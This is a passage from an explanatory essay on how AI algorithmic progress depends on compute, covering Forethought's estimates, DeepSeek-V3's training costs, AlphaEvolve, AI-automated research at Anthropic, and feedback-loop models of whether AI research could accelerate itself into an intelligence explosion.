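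Forethought sees little difference between −0.2 and 0 until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula gives a threefold difference after only a thousandfold increase, as the table shows. Forethought is cautious in its conclusion anyway, giving a 10 to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software improvements alone could within a year match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

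### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

In its later notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought estimates that better algorithms brought a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 at the compute budgets developers actually had, but only a 155-fold gain for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The training that produced reasoning models probably depends on scale as well. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. A model that almost never succeeds gives the method little to reinforce. Forethought thinks such training therefore probably works better at larger scale, though nobody has measured how the gain grows with compute.

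Josephson reports that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed to comply with American export controls. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on the faster H100. Better algorithms, including a mixture of experts and a form of attention that needs less memory, let DeepSeek use about an eleventh of the chip time. But DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale, so a laboratory with much less compute would have gained less from them. The 2.8 million hours also exclude any experiments DeepSeek ran beforehand.

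Forethought points out that this history can support opposite forecasts. If most past gains depended on growing compute budgets, progress on a fixed supply of chips should be slower than the usual estimates suggest. But if each new scale of compute makes different algorithms feasible, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers would find at the scale where compute stopped growing. There could be much more to discover at 10³² FLOP than there was at 10²⁷.

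If algorithmic progress depends on compute, a limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than people have assumed, because better algorithms would weaken it more slowly. A plan to hold back algorithms while compute keeps growing would probably fail, because more compute makes the good ones obvious. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly made version might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, which would be hard to overlook.

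### AlphaEvolve

Computers can search for better algorithms. In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system that starts with a working program and a second program that scores it. A language model reads some of the best versions so far and suggests changes to the code. The system runs and scores each new version, then keeps the good ones to build on in the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method applied twice. At Google, it also made an important matrix calculation in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, and it made a version of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster.

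A 1% saving equals about ten days of hardware progress at one doubling every two years. That is small, but the saving applies to a very large bill, and the engineers could spend their time on something else. The search is close to what Sutton recommends, since it replaces an expert's judgement with many attempts and an automatic test. Every attempt takes compute to generate and test, so the search is a poor example of insight replacing compute. It also works only where a program can score the result quickly. A program can check in moments whether a matrix calculation is correct and fast, but testing whether a new network design is better may take a large training run.

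### Evidence from automated research

AI companies now report that their models do much of the work of building the next ones. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own measurements of its product. AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in the few months to August 2026. Anthropic has also reported that its models can speed up training code considerably, but it found no sustained twofold acceleration in overall progress.

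These findings are compatible, because a task can become much faster even if the whole project does not. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple example in which training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Some improvements also have a natural limit, such as a chip's peak speed. Progress may then come in spurts, which end when the part that AI can't improve makes up most of the cost.

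They mainly ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find further improvements faster. They measure the strength of this feedback loop by multiplying the effects along it. In an invented example, if algorithms that are 1% better make models 0.5% more capable, and models that are 1% more capable find improvements 0.8% faster, the loop's strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

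Existing discoveries also make new ones easier or harder to find. If this effect raises the speed of discovery by 0.3% for every 1% improvement in algorithms, the two effects together raise it by 0.7%. Progress speeds up by itself only if the total is greater than 1%. Below that, each improvement is proportionally smaller than the one before, and growth slows unless somebody adds people or chips.

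Cunningham and colleagues apply this to real data by measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4 and 15% to a factor of 4. They call this a rough calculation and think the true figure has been rising, so they don't rule out that progress will cross the threshold soon. The 9% figure relies on people's own reports of their productivity, which can be badly wrong.

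Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are more inclined to expect an explosion. They consider the case where AI does all the research. Progress then accelerates if a quantity called the returns to research effort is above 1, and slows if it is below 1. An analysis of past data found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

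Those values, 1.2 to 1.9, may be too high if the supply of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues show that, on a steady growth path, the returns equal the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought calculates that language models' efficiency would have improved only about half as fast at a constant scale. Halving efficiency growth halves the returns to roughly 0.6 to 1, which is at or below the threshold. This correction is rough because the three areas may depend on scale less than language models do, but it is large enough to change the forecast.

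Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They write that if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Better methods for predicting large-scale results from small experiments could remove that obstacle, and in some situations AI systems already predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model from October 2026, omits shortages of training and experimental compute, so its conditions for an explosion hold only if neither shortage limits progress.

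Training time may be a separate limit on progress. A large training run can take three months or more, and a company that invents a better algorithm in the first week of a run must either wait for the run to finish or start again. Developers can shorten the wait by training an existing model further, or by using methods that reach the same level with less computation. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time either would save.
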